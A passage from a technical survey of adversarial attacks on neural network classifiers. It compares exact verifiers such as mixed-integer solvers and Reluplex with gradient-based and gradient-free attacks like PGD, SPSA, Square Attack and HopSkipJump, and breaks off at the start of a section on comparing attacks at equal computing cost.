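A ReLU network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off, and the inputs that share an on–off pattern form a region with flat sides. A single unit is enough to reproduce the two crossings of the earlier example:

m(δ) = 3 − δ − 5 · max(−δ − 0.2, 0).

For δ ≥ −0.2 the unit is off and the margin is 3 − δ. The weakest perturbation there that brings the margin to zero is δ = 3, with energy 9. For δ < −0.2 the unit is on, the margin is 4 + 4δ, and the weakest such perturbation is δ = −1, with energy 1. Comparing the two regions gives the true minimum, δ = −1, whereas gradient descent from the original input goes to δ = 3.

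The same procedure works for inputs with many entries. Energy is a convex function and the limits of each region are linear, so finding the weakest perturbation within a region is a convex problem for each wrong class. But there can be too many regions to search one by one, since a network with only 72 ReLU units has up to 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, on–off patterns. Many of these patterns are impossible and most of the others occur too far from the input to matter, but an exact solver has to prove this before ruling them out.

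### Encoding a unit with an on–off variable

Mixed-integer programming lets a solver handle the regions together. It combines ordinary variables with others that must be whole numbers, here a variable a that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Call the unit's input z = −δ − 0.2 and its output y. An attack has already succeeded at δ = 3, so the solver need only consider δ between −3 and 3, where z lies between −3.2 and 2.8. The unit then becomes four inequalities:

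y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 2.8a, y ≤ z + 3.2(1 − a).

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. The solver minimises δ² subject to these inequalities and the condition for an error, 3 − δ − 5y ≤ 0.

Solvers usually start with a relaxation, an easier problem in which a can take any value from 0 to 1. Here the relaxation allows δ = 0 with a = 0.5 and y = 1, which satisfies the condition for an error, so it gives only the trivial lower bound of zero. The solver then branches by fixing a, which gives an energy of 9 for a = 0 and 1 for a = 1. In a larger network, the solver can discard a whole branch of patterns as soon as the branch's relaxation needs more energy than the best perturbation found so far.

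Tighter limits on z can make branching unnecessary. If perturbations are limited to at most 0.9, z lies between −1.1 and 0.7 and the relaxed margin never falls below 0.4, so the relaxation alone proves that none of them can cause an error. If δ is limited to 0.2 or less, the unit never switches on, so the solver doesn't need the variable a.

The 2017 solver gets most of its speed from such limits. It first computes rough limits for every unit, then computes tighter ones only where they might help. On an MNIST network with 4,804 units, it took an average of 3.5 seconds per image to decide whether a max-norm change of 0.1 could cause an error. The average rose to 58 seconds when the solver ignored the 0.1 restriction while computing the limits, and it was 77 minutes when the solver replaced each unit's two limits with one symmetric limit. On a larger network with 48,064 units, only about 312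 units per image could switch within the allowed changes.

Minimising the perturbation's energy instead of its largest change adds no binary variables, but it makes the objective quadratic, so the attacker needs a solver that accepts quadratic objectives.

### Why no solver is fast on every network

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced an exact solver for ReLU networks and proved that the verification problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed adversarial perturbation is quick to check by running the network on it, but a method guaranteed to find one quickly whenever one exists would also quickly solve a large family of problems with no known fast solution.

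One such problem, 3-SAT, shows where the difficulty comes from. The task is to decide whether yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause might be "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the ReLU unit max(x₂ − x₁ − x₃, 0) outputs 1 if this clause is violated and 0 otherwise. The expression x − max(2x − 1, 0) is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so it can rule out fractional answers. A network with one hidden layer can add up these terms, so deciding whether any input brings the total to zero is the same as deciding whether the formula can be satisfied.

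NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and some networks that look hard can still be checked in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Four of the competing tools answered all 100 correctly.

Reluplex also avoids most of the branching. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, and at first allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the algorithm repairs these inconsistencies as it runs and splits a unit into its on and off cases only when necessary.

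### Carlini and Wagner's attack against the true minimum

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check how close the penalty attack comes to the optimum. Their MNIST network had 24 hidden units per layer, fewer than 100 in total, and was 97% accurate. They trained a second copy with Mądry and colleagues' method.

For ten images and all nine wrong labels, they started from the attack's result and used Reluplex to check whether a smaller perturbation existed. They then used binary search to narrow the range of possible minimum distances to 0.001. They measured distance with the max norm and the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), but not energy. The table covers only the searches that finished. Its last column averages the individual reductions, so it may not match the ratio of the mean distances.

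| Training and norm | Searches finished | Attack's mean distance | Exact mean distance | Mean reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, max norm | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial, max norm | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues set aside the third row because so few searches finished. They conclude from the rest that iterative attacks are nearly optimal, which supports Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that other attacks using only gradients would do little better than PGD. In many cases, however, the gap was larger than average, with the true minimum 30 or 40% smaller than the attack's result. On the adversarially trained network, the exact max-norm distances for the digit 9 were 21 to 47% smaller.

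In the cases with the largest gaps, as in the one-entry example, the gradient at the original image led away from the nearest error. After a small step towards the exact solution, gradient descent found it. Random steps hardly helped, probably because an MNIST image has 784 entries, so a random step moves only about 1/28 of its length in any given direction. When the attack did badly on an image for one wrong label, it often did badly for others too.

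The finished searches may also be atypical. On the ordinary network, the attack's mean max-norm distance was 0.042 for the finished searches but 0.063 for all 90, so Reluplex tended to finish when the perturbation was small. For the unfinished searches, the paper uses the smallest perturbation Reluplex had found, which understates any remaining gap. There is also a bias in the other direction, because Carlini and Wagner designed the attack for the ℓ2 norm and it may be weaker under the other two.

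Even with these errors, the attack gave an accurate comparison of the two networks. On the 35 searches that finished for both networks under the max norm, adversarial training raised the mean exact distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The mean distance found by the attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. In seven of the 35 cases, though, adversarial training reduced the exact distance, by an average of 12.8%.

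### The errors that PGD missed

The mixed-integer study tested a fixed-budget attack on larger networks, again under the max norm. The table covers four MNIST networks of 4,804 units, each trained to withstand changes up to the limit shown. The last column is calculated from the others and excludes images the network misclassified without a perturbation.

| Limit | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
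|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The exact solver took 3.5 to 7.3 seconds per image on average, and settled every image in the test set.

PGD's 43% miss rate on the vulnerable images and the average gap of 12% measure different things. PGD failed mostly on images whose minimum distance was just below the limit, where only a small part of the permitted region causes an error. It might have succeeded on many of them with a slightly larger limit, so a high miss rate doesn't require a large average gap. The paper's analysis of success at each distance also used a single random start per image, and PGD might have succeeded on some of the missed images with restarts.

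The same paper computed exact minimum distances for two small MNIST networks, with two and three layers of 20 units, but compared them with certified lower bounds instead of attacks. Under the max norm, the best lower bound was less than half the true minimum. This error is far larger than the average error Carlini and colleagues found for the penalty attack, although the networks differed. So if an attack and a certificate disagree by a factor of two, most of the difference may well come from the certificate.

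Later comparisons have produced mixed results. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) tested attacks on the UG100 benchmark and found them very reliable at approximating the distance to the decision boundary. Attacks can be reliable in this sense even if their errors aren't small, because if an attack always overestimated the distance by a tenth, its estimates could still be corrected accurately.

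*E-Globe* (2026) reports less favourable results for PGD. On 100 CIFAR-10 images with max-norm limits of 0.01 and 0.03, PGD's estimates of the worst-case margin often had optimality gaps above 0.2, while the paper's own method stayed below 0.005. But PGD ran for only 0.002 seconds on average, and an error in the margin does not translate directly into an error in distance. The margin at any permitted point is an upper bound on the lowest margin, whether or not the model errs there, so the paper is wrong to say that PGD gives no valid bound when it finds no adversarial example.

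### Estimates with a proven error

A limit on how fast the margin can change can also be used to check an attack without an exact solution, because it gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest error. In the one-unit network, the margin is 3 at the original input and never changes faster than 4 per unit of distance, so the nearest error is at least 0.75 away. The attack's perturbation has length 3, which is at most four times the minimum according to this bound and actually three times the minimum.

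The argument gives a much tighter bound for inputs near the boundary. At δ = 2.5 the margin is 0.5 and its slope is −1 everywhere within a distance of 0.5, so the nearest error is exactly 0.5 away and gradient descent finds it. More generally, suppose that near the input the margin falls by at most 5.5 per unit of distance in any direction, and by at least 5 along the attack's path. Then the attack's distance is at most 1.1 times the minimum, an excess of at most about 0.8 dB.

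*On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Estimation Error* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) proposes two ways to estimate the Euclidean distance to the decision boundary that require little computation, and bounds their error for inputs close enough to the boundary. For inputs farther away, the gradient can change too much for such a guarantee, and an attack is most likely to move toward a boundary crossing that isn't the nearest.

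*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) covers the input space with a grid instead. If the grid is fine enough, the smallest adversarial distance on it exceeds the true minimum by at most half the grid spacing. How fine the grid must be depends on the gap between the class scores at each grid point and on how fast those scores can change, so points near the boundary require a finer grid. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of entries the attacker may change.

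### How large a network can a verifier handle?

Ladner and colleagues report on 13 tools that competed in July 2026. A year earlier, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted eight teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses a graphics card to compute linear bounds on a network's output, and branches on individual units when the bounds are too loose. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

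The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which ranged from changes to a single pixel to small changes to all 150,528 inputs. But the number of parameters does not reliably predict difficulty. On two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of 200 problems, for changes of one brightness level. Another tool, ACT, claimed to settle all 200, but the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known adversarial examples and warn that the benchmark may not expose false proofs.

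Verification remains slow even for networks trained to make it easier. On six convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. On one wide CIFAR-10 network, it ran out of time on 14.3% of problems. The competition drew 60 problems from this set, over-representing the harder ones, and the winner solved 38.

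Errors in a verifier's code can also make its answer wrong. One benchmark hides adversarial examples where PGD has trouble finding them, and the tool NeuralSAT gave wrong answers on eight of the benchmark's 60 problems. Rounding can also cause errors close to the decision boundary. The competition now lets a counterexample refute another tool's proof only if it works in a reference run without any tolerance. Rounding matters particularly for minimum-power perturbations, because they end where the margin is zero and a small error can decide the label.

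Most of the competition's image problems set a fixed limit on the perturbation's max norm. Repeating the test with different limits would give a minimum distance, but the published results do not include one. *FocusBranch* (2026) instead limits the number of changed pixels, and verified 2,799 of 3,189 problems with limits of three to six pixels.

Certificates can be even looser for energy, because a method that keeps only a separate range for each entry replaces the ball of permitted perturbations with a box whose corners lie well outside the ball. In the linear example with weights (1, 7) and a margin of 20, such a method certifies a distance of 2.5 instead of the true 2.83. With 256 equal weights, it would certify a sixteenth of the true distance, which is 24 dB too low. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) gives tighter ℓ2 bounds and considerably narrows the gap between certificates and PGD on three MNIST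 and CIFAR-10 networks. However, it compares worst-case margins at fixed distances, and neither the certificates nor PGD gives the exact margin.

### From small networks to large ones

Carlini and colleagues expect a defence that fails on a large data set to fail on a small one too, where an exact solver can expose the failure. Passing the small test is therefore some evidence, though not a guarantee, that a defence will work on large problems. An attack's accuracy may carry over less reliably. An attack that comes within 12% of the minimum on a network with fewer than 100 units could do worse on one with millions, because each additional unit can create another region and another misleading local minimum.

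The choice of networks may also make attacks look better than they are. Exact solvers finish fastest when few units can switch near the input, which also makes the network almost linear there, so following its gradient works well. The evidence for this bias is mixed. Carlini and colleagues found the adversarially trained network much easier to verify than the other, but the attack's average max-norm gap was the same on both, and about as many units switched between the original and adversarial images in each.

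One way to extend exact checks is to change the network. In the mixed-integer study, setting the smallest 80% of first-layer weights and 25% of second-layer weights to zero in a 500-unit MNIST network barely changed the test error, from 4.18% to 4.22%. It narrowed the interval for the error under attack from 14.4–30.8% to 15.0–18.3%. The result applies to the altered network, so it can be used to test an attack but not to certify the original model.

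None of these measurements gives the gap between a gradient attack and the exact minimum energy. If the 12% average held for the ℓ2 norm, the attack would use 1.1 dB more power than necessary, and a 40% gap would mean 4.4 dB. The radio classifiers discussed earlier take 256 input entries, fewer than the 784 of an MNIST image, so input size would not prevent an exact check. Whether Ke and Wang's "theoretically minimal" perturbations could be checked exactly would depend mainly on how many of the network's units can switch within the distance that their attack reports.

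## Attacks that search without gradients

An exact solver needs every weight of a network, and a gradient attack needs its derivatives. Many real attackers have neither, because they can only submit inputs to someone else's model and read its outputs. Attacks that need only this access also help researchers test defences that make gradients useless.

Decision-based attacks use only the model's predicted class, while score-based attacks also use its logits or probabilities. Evolutionary attacks keep a population of candidate perturbations and combine the better ones.

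### Following the boundary with labels alone

The Boundary Attack starts from an input that the model already misclassifies, such as another image or random noise. Each iteration proposes a random move that keeps the distance to the original input x unchanged, followed by a short move towards x. If the model still misclassifies the new point, the attack accepts it; otherwise it tries again from the previous point. It lengthens its moves when many proposals succeed and shortens them when few do.

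This attack escapes the tip of the parabola that trapped DeepFool because it tests a point some distance away instead of relying on the gradient, which has no sideways component at the tip. From (0, 2), a sideways move of 0.5 along the circle around the original input leads to (0.5, 1.94), where the model is wrong by a clear margin. The attack can then shorten the perturbation from 2 to 1.85 before reaching the boundary again.

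HopSkipJump replaces the blind proposals with an estimate of the boundary's direction. It uses binary search to find a boundary point between a misclassified input and x, then tests many random points near it. It adds up the directions that lead to an error and subtracts those that don't. The result approximates −∇m, the direction in which the margin falls fastest. The attack steps in that direction, into the region of errors, then uses binary search again to return to the boundary at a point closer to x. The Brendel–Bethge attack also follows the boundary, but computes its direction with one gradient.

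A ray search treats the distance from x to the first error as a function of direction alone. In the linear example, this distance is √8 in the best direction and √8/cos θ at an angle θ from it. The function changes smoothly even though the label doesn't, but computing each value takes a binary search. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds on Sign-OPT, an attack that avoids most of these searches by turning the ray slightly and testing a single point at the old distance. The new ray is shorter if the model misclassifies that point, and normally longer otherwise.

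### Estimating a slope from scores

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, SPSA, is an optimisation method from 1992 that Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turned into an attack. It draws a vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 at random, evaluates the margin on both sides of the current point, and computes

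v · (m(x + rv) − m(x − rv)) / 2r,

where r is the size of the test step. The average of this quantity over many draws of v estimates the gradient. In the linear example, with weights (1, 7), the draw (1, 1) gives (8, 8) and the draw (1, −1) gives (−6, 6). Their average is (1, 7), the exact gradient. The attack then takes a step and projects the result back into the permitted region, as PGD does.

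Square Attack changes one randomly placed square of the image at a time and keeps the change if it lowers the margin, so it doesn't need to estimate a gradient. Under a max-norm limit, it sets the perturbation of each colour channel in the square to +ε or −ε. The ℓ2 version moves energy from one part of the perturbation to another, so the total stays at the limit. The squares shrink during the run. Each iteration takes one forward pass. AutoAttack, a widely used ensemble, includes Square Attack because it doesn't rely on gradients.

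A newer method, GS-PowerHP, comes from Xu (2026), in *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations*. It maximises a score f, here the negative of a loss that combines a margin with the perturbation's norm, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack. Each iteration draws points x_k from a normal distribution around the current point μ, with standard deviation σ, and averages

(x_k − μ) e^(N f(x_k)).

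The exponential gives the best points most of the weight, and a larger N increases their share. In the experiments, the attack takes a step of fixed length in the averaged direction and then reduces σ slightly, so the search starts broad and gradually becomes finer.

On the earlier one-entry margin, (δ + 1)(3 − δ)e^(−δ), gradient descent moves right from 0 and crosses the boundary at 3, although the nearest crossing is at −1. If GS-PowerHP samples −1 and 1, where the margins are 0 and 1.47, the two perturbations have the same norm, so only the margins affect their relative weights. The point at −1 gets about four times the weight of the point at 1 when N = 1, and over 1,500 times the weight when N = 5, so the attack moves left, towards the nearest crossing.

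### Breeding perturbations

GenAttack keeps a population of perturbations within a max-norm limit and ranks them by how high the model scores the wrong class relative to the others. It picks parents at random, favouring higher-ranked ones. Each child takes each entry from one of two parents, and the attack then changes some of the child's entries at random. The attack copies the best candidate unchanged into the next generation, so the best score never gets worse.

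The one-pixel attack needs only five numbers per candidate, two for a pixel's position and three for its new colour. It makes a child by adding half the difference between two candidates to a third, and replaces the parent if the child does better. Searching five numbers is easier than searching thousands, but the resulting perturbation can have high power. Turning a black pixel white has an energy of 3, or a norm of 1.73. That is 20 dB more power than a perturbation with a norm of 0.17, the mean that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed on CIFAR-10.

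CMA-ES, a more elaborate evolutionary method, learns which entries to change together and stores this information in a matrix with one row and one column per entry. In Xu's tests on MNIST, its perturbations had 0.6 dB less power than those of GS-PowerHP, but on CIFAR-10 they had 14 dB more. For ImageNet photographs with 150,528 entries each, the matrix would have needed 165 GB of memory, so Xu left CMA-ES out of those tests.

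### What a missing gradient costs

An attacker can recover the gradient of a linear model exactly by changing one input entry at a time. For an input with n entries, this takes n + 1 forward passes, or 257 for the radio signals discussed earlier, 3,073 for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,529 for an ImageNet photograph. Backpropagation needs one forward and one backward pass for any n.

The attacker can stop early and accept a rougher estimate. If the tests cover q random directions, the attacker needs about n/q times the minimum power, by the rule that Fawzi and colleagues proved for random subspaces. With 200 directions, the excess over the minimum is 1 dB for the radio signal, 12 dB for CIFAR-10 and 29 dB for ImageNet.

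Labels carry less information than scores. Ma and colleagues calculate how accurate Sign-OPT's gradient estimate is when each test gives only a sign. For large n, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient averages about 2q/(πn), compared with q/n when the attacker sees the scores. Having only signs adds another 2 dB. With 200 directions on a CIFAR-10 image, the estimate is typically 78 degrees from the true gradient.

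An attack makes many such estimates, and their sideways errors partly cancel from step to step. On a linear model, only the total number of directions tested matters, so ten rough steps work as well as one step that tests ten times as many directions. On a curved model, the gradient changes along the way, so earlier tests gradually become less useful.

Uesato and colleagues found that SPSA needed more computation on larger images, although they also used a different network for each data set. On CIFAR-10, SPSA reduced an undefended network's accuracy from 94.5% to below 5% with 2,048 forward passes per image. On ImageNet, with up to 300 iterations, the remaining accuracy depended heavily on how many gradient estimates SPSA averaged per iteration.

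| Estimates per iteration | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

NES differs from SPSA mainly in drawing its random directions from a normal distribution, which evidently made no difference here. ZOO, which changes one pixel value at a time, was much weaker, but Uesato and colleagues ran it without the shortcuts its designers had used on ImageNet.

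If an attacker searches only s directions, the search effort depends on s instead of the number of entries, n. When those directions together contain a share ρ of the gradient's energy, the power needed on a linear model is 1/ρ times the minimum. Smooth patterns may capture a larger share than random directions do, and several decision-based attacks search only these patterns. One of them, Triangle Attack, reached a mean ℓ2 distance of 12.1 on an ImageNet vision transformer after 2,000 queries, while HopSkipJump reached 19.4. Square Attack's patches similarly exploit the tendency of neighbouring pixels to affect an image network together.

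### One network, two kinds of attack

A fair comparison of PGD and SPSA uses the same network, norm and limit for both. Uesato and colleagues made one on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, allowing changes of up to 8 brightness levels per entry. PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 47% and SPSA reduced it to 51%. SPSA alone succeeded on only 0.2% of images, about two in their sample of 1,000, so PGD alone must have succeeded on roughly 4%.

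SPSA did slightly worse than PGD, even though it used about 8,000 times as many passes through the network per iteration. Each SPSA iteration averaged 8,192 estimates, and each estimate takes two forward passes. A PGD iteration takes one forward and one backward pass.

That test used a fixed max-norm budget, so it provides little evidence about minimum power. For the ℓ2 norm, the best available comparisons are between attacks on different networks. Sign-OPT's perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-101 for ImageNet had a mean norm of 4.75 after 10,000 queries. DDN needed 0.38 on another ImageNet network with 100 gradients, which is 22 dB less power. Xu's GS-PowerHP and Carlini and Wagner's attack were both tested on ImageNet networks with the least likely class as the target. After conversion to the same pixel scale, their mean norms were 17.9 and 2.22, a gap of 18 dB. GS-PowerHP's mean excludes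 the 22 of 100 images on which it failed. Differences between the networks may account for part of either gap, but both gaps are consistent with the expectation that attacks without gradients need much more power when n is large and the number of queries is limited.

### The defences that SPSA broke

Gradient-free search is most useful when a defence has made the gradient unreliable. Uesato and colleagues re-examined four published defences with stronger attacks, and they report in their abstract that gradient-free methods reduced the accuracy of several to near zero. SPSA was responsible for two of the four. The table also includes the adversarially trained network for comparison. A "transferred" perturbation is one the attacker made for a different model.

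| Defence | Earlier attack | Accuracy | New attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, ImageNet | PGD, transferred | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | FGSM, transferred | 75% | SPSA | 10% |
| Denoising network, ImageNet | Transferred | 75% | PGD on the whole system | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Transferred from 21 fixed versions | 36% | Gradients averaged over random draws | 1% |
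| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

JPEG compression rounds numbers, so it has no useful derivative. SPSA doesn't need one, because it treats the compression and the classifier as a single function and uses only its output. PixelDefend adjusts each image to make it more likely under a generative model before classifying it. This adjustment is a long optimisation, and gradients vanish when backpropagated through it. SPSA avoids that problem too, but it was so slow against PixelDefend that Uesato and colleagues could test only 100 images. A longer search might have found more errors.

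The denoising network is differentiable. Its 75% accuracy came from an evaluation that computed perturbations against the classifier without the denoiser, then tested them on the complete system. PGD with access to the complete system fooled the network on every image, so no gradient-free attack was needed to expose the flaw in the evaluation.

Even for JPEG compression, the attack that SPSA beat was a transferred one. A gradient attacker could have used a smooth approximation of the rounding instead. SPSA's practical advantage is that the attacker doesn't have to analyse the defence to find such an approximation.

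A gradient-free attack can fail against gradient masking. In Schwinn and colleagues' tests on a CIFAR-10 defence, even PGD found more errors than the gradient-free attack did. A defence may also survive such an attack only because the query budget was small.

### Does random search escape local minima?

Random search can break a masked defence without coping any better with non-convexity, although breaking one is sometimes taken as evidence that it does. In the one-entry example, when the model rounds its input to the nearest tenth, PGD never moves. SPSA with a test step of 0.2 measures margins of 2.75 on the right and 3.13 on the left, so it moves right and reaches the crossing at 3. It overcomes the masking but still misses the weakest perturbation.

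With a test step of 1, SPSA moves left and finds the weakest perturbation. In one dimension, its formula gives exactly the average slope that Schwinn and colleagues approximated with gradients from several nearby points. Long test steps therefore help an attacker get past some local minima, whether or not the attack uses gradients.

SPSA's estimates help less as the dimension grows. In the earlier ten-entry example, the overall margin is the largest of ten single-entry margins. If the signs in v are mixed, both of SPSA's test points contain an entry at +1, so both margins are 1.47 and their difference is zero. The difference is nonzero only when all ten signs agree, which happens on average once in 512 draws. This is an extreme case. If the margin were the sum of the entries' values, every draw would carry some information about each entry, mixed with noise from the others. Averaging as many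 draws as there are entries would then give about 84% of the entries the right sign.

SPSA can provably converge to the global minimum under certain conditions, but Uesato and colleagues note that their attack doesn't meet those conditions exactly. Their adversarially trained network is the better test, because they had no particular reason to suspect masked gradients in it. If PGD had often stopped in poor local optima that finite steps could leave, SPSA should have succeeded on many images where PGD failed. It did so on about two in a thousand, and extra PGD restarts might have found those as well. The two attacks also reached similar final margins on almost every image. This counts against the claim that PGD often gets stuck in such optima for fixed budgets under the max norm, though both attacks may have missed the same better solutions.

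Xu's experiments on artificial functions give clearer evidence because the functions' best values are known. The Rastrigin function has a regular grid of local optima about one unit apart and a highest value of 0. With 100 variables and 2,000 iterations of 500 samples, GS-PowerHP averaged −4.2 and CMA-ES −6.5. Another smoothing method, ZOSLGHd, averaged −99.5. Its mean squared error was 0.99 per variable, which means it ended one local optimum away from the best point in practically every variable. None of these methods used gradients, so avoiding gradients is evidently not enough to escape local optima, and the design of the search matters a great deal.

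Regular bumps also suit methods that smooth the function, because the bumps average out. A network's margin may not have such regular bumps. Xu proves that for a large enough N, the smoothed function has stationary points only near the global optimum, provided that optimum is unique and the search stays within bounds. The proof covers unnormalised steps, but the experiments use normalised ones. A large N also makes the estimate depend on the rare samples that land near the optimum. An attack that draws ten samples per iteration in 150,528 dimensions may never draw one.

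### GS-PowerHP against Square Attack

Xu ran both attacks on the same 100 images from each data set, targeting the class with the lowest predicted probability. The table lists the mean ℓ2 norm with pixels scaled from −1 to 1, which doubles distances relative to the usual scale. The query counts are the reported iterations multiplied by the forward passes per iteration, which is ten for GS-PowerHP and one for Square Attack.

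| Data | GS-PowerHP: norm, success, queries | Square Attack: norm, success, queries |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.68, 100%, 12,470 | 9.76, 100%, 887 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.67, 100%, 5,970 | 9.85, 100%, 471 |
| ImageNet | 35.8, 78%, 13,890 | 49.94, 100%, 2,209 |

Going by the norms, GS-PowerHP used 6.4 dB less power on MNIST, 15.4 dB less on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 dB less on ImageNet, but it used 6 to 14 times as many queries. Counting only iterations would hide most of the difference in queries and would make GS-PowerHP look faster on ImageNet.

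The norms are not a fair comparison either, as Xu partly acknowledges by noting that the attacks have different objectives and stopping rules. GS-PowerHP tries to shrink its perturbation, while Square Attack uses the full limit it is given and stops when the model errs. On MNIST the limit was 10, so a mean norm of 9.76 mostly reflects that setting. On CIFAR-10 Xu tried limits of 1, 10, 15, 20 and 40. If 1 was too small for most images, the next option was 10, even if a smaller limit would have worked. A proper test would run Square Attack at several limits for each image, record the smallest that worked, and include the extra queries in the attack's query count.

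The gap almost disappears in a test that gave Square Attack a different norm limit, 30. The test used an adversarially trained ImageNet network and counted any wrong label as a success. Both attacks succeeded on all 100 images, with mean norms of 25.8 for GS-PowerHP and 27.2 for Square Attack, a difference of 0.5 dB.

The comparison with GS-PowerOpt, Xu's earlier method, isolates the effect of shrinking σ more cleanly because the two attacks differ only in this. On ImageNet, reducing σ during the run raised the success rate from 61% to 80% and lowered the mean norm by 1 dB, from 45.3 to 40.5.

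### Borrowing another network's gradient

An attacker who can't differentiate the target may be able to differentiate a similar network. Ma and colleagues add the gradients of such surrogate networks to the random directions of a ray search. Their attack, Prior-OPT, first makes all the directions perpendicular to each other. It then combines the random ones into a single direction, using one query to choose the sign of each. Finally, it measures how fast the distance to the boundary changes along that direction and along each surrogate's, and weights them accordingly. Each of these measurements takes a binary search.

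The measured weights matter when a surrogate is good. Prior-Sign-OPT, a version that uses fewer queries, gives every direction a weight of +1 or −1 instead. If one surrogate's gradient were exactly right, adding 49 useless random directions at equal weight would reduce the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient from 1 to 0.14.

The table shows mean ℓ2 distances over 1,000 ImageNet images for attacks on a vision transformer, where any wrong label counts as success. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, while ConViT is closer in design to the target.

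| Attack | 1,000 queries | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 37.8 | 19.4 | 9.0 | 5.6 |
| Sign-OPT | 51.1 | 25.3 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 | 42.8 | 22.7 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 and ConViT | 26.5 | 11.3 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

With both surrogates, Prior-OPT ended 3.9 dB below HopSkipJump and 2.1 dB below Sign-OPT. With ResNet-50 alone, it ended 1.1 dB above Sign-OPT, which used no surrogate, so the claim that Prior-OPT significantly surpasses every other method in untargeted attacks is too broad. It also did badly in targeted attacks, where its mean distance with both surrogates was 12.7 after 20,000 queries, compared with 8.9 for HopSkipJump and 7.5 for Prior-Sign-OPT.

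HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT work with labels alone, whereas Prior-OPT also needs surrogates, which are trained networks that resemble the target. The query count excludes the forward and backward passes through these surrogates. That is reasonable if the attacker pays for each query to the target or risks detection with it, but the count does not measure total computation. The comparison also doesn't show that search without gradients matches gradient attacks, because much of Prior-OPT's improvement comes from the surrogates' gradients.

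### Alternating attack steps with direct search

*Optimization by Directional Attacks* (Bouchet and Vidal, 2025) combines gradient attacks with derivative-free search on a single network. Each iteration first runs a gradient attack, such as a variant of FGSM, and accepts the result if it improves the objective. A derivative-free method called covering direct search then starts from the best point so far. It tests a point in a ball of fixed radius to explore unvisited areas, and if that fails to improve the objective, it tests shorter steps in both directions along n perpendicular axes. The radius for these shorter steps grows after a success and shrinks after a failure.

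The direct search guarantees that the sequence of best points approaches local solutions even if every attack step fails, and the attack steps only make the search faster. The hybrid outperformed the alternatives on two of three test problems, including one that steered an image classifier's outputs towards a fixed target. On the third, a model of a chemical reaction, it needed fewer passes through the network than direct search alone but took more time. Attack steps alone were unreliable, but the direct search often moved the solution to where they could make progress again.

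Bouchet and Vidal optimised a network's output rather than searching for the weakest perturbation, so these results don't rank the hybrid against DDN or Carlini and Wagner's attack. Their formulation does cover the minimum-norm problem, but the number of tests is an obstacle. Unless the search stops at the first improvement, each round of steps along the axes takes 6,144 forward passes for a CIFAR-10 image and 301,056 for an ImageNet photograph.

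A local guarantee also doesn't ensure that the search finds the second crossing. In the one-entry example, a hybrid that has reached δ = 3 searches a ball of radius 1, from 2 to 4, and finds nothing better. The ball would need a radius of more than 4 to include perturbations just beyond −1. Searching a ball that large takes little computation in one dimension, but in hundreds of dimensions random points in it would almost never land near the better crossing.

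## Comparing attacks at equal computing cost

Papers that introduce an attack usually compare it with older ones on unequal terms. For example, Rony and colleagues gave the full penalty attack about 54,000 gradients per MNIST digit but gave DDN 100 or 1,000. To rank attacks fairly, researchers need to test them all on the same networks and images, with the same limit on passes, and score them by the same measure.

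### Two measures that can disagree

Suppose two attacks find perturbations for the same five inputs, all of which the model classifies correctly when unperturbed. The table gives invented ℓ2 distances for these perturbations.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Median | Successes at size 1 |
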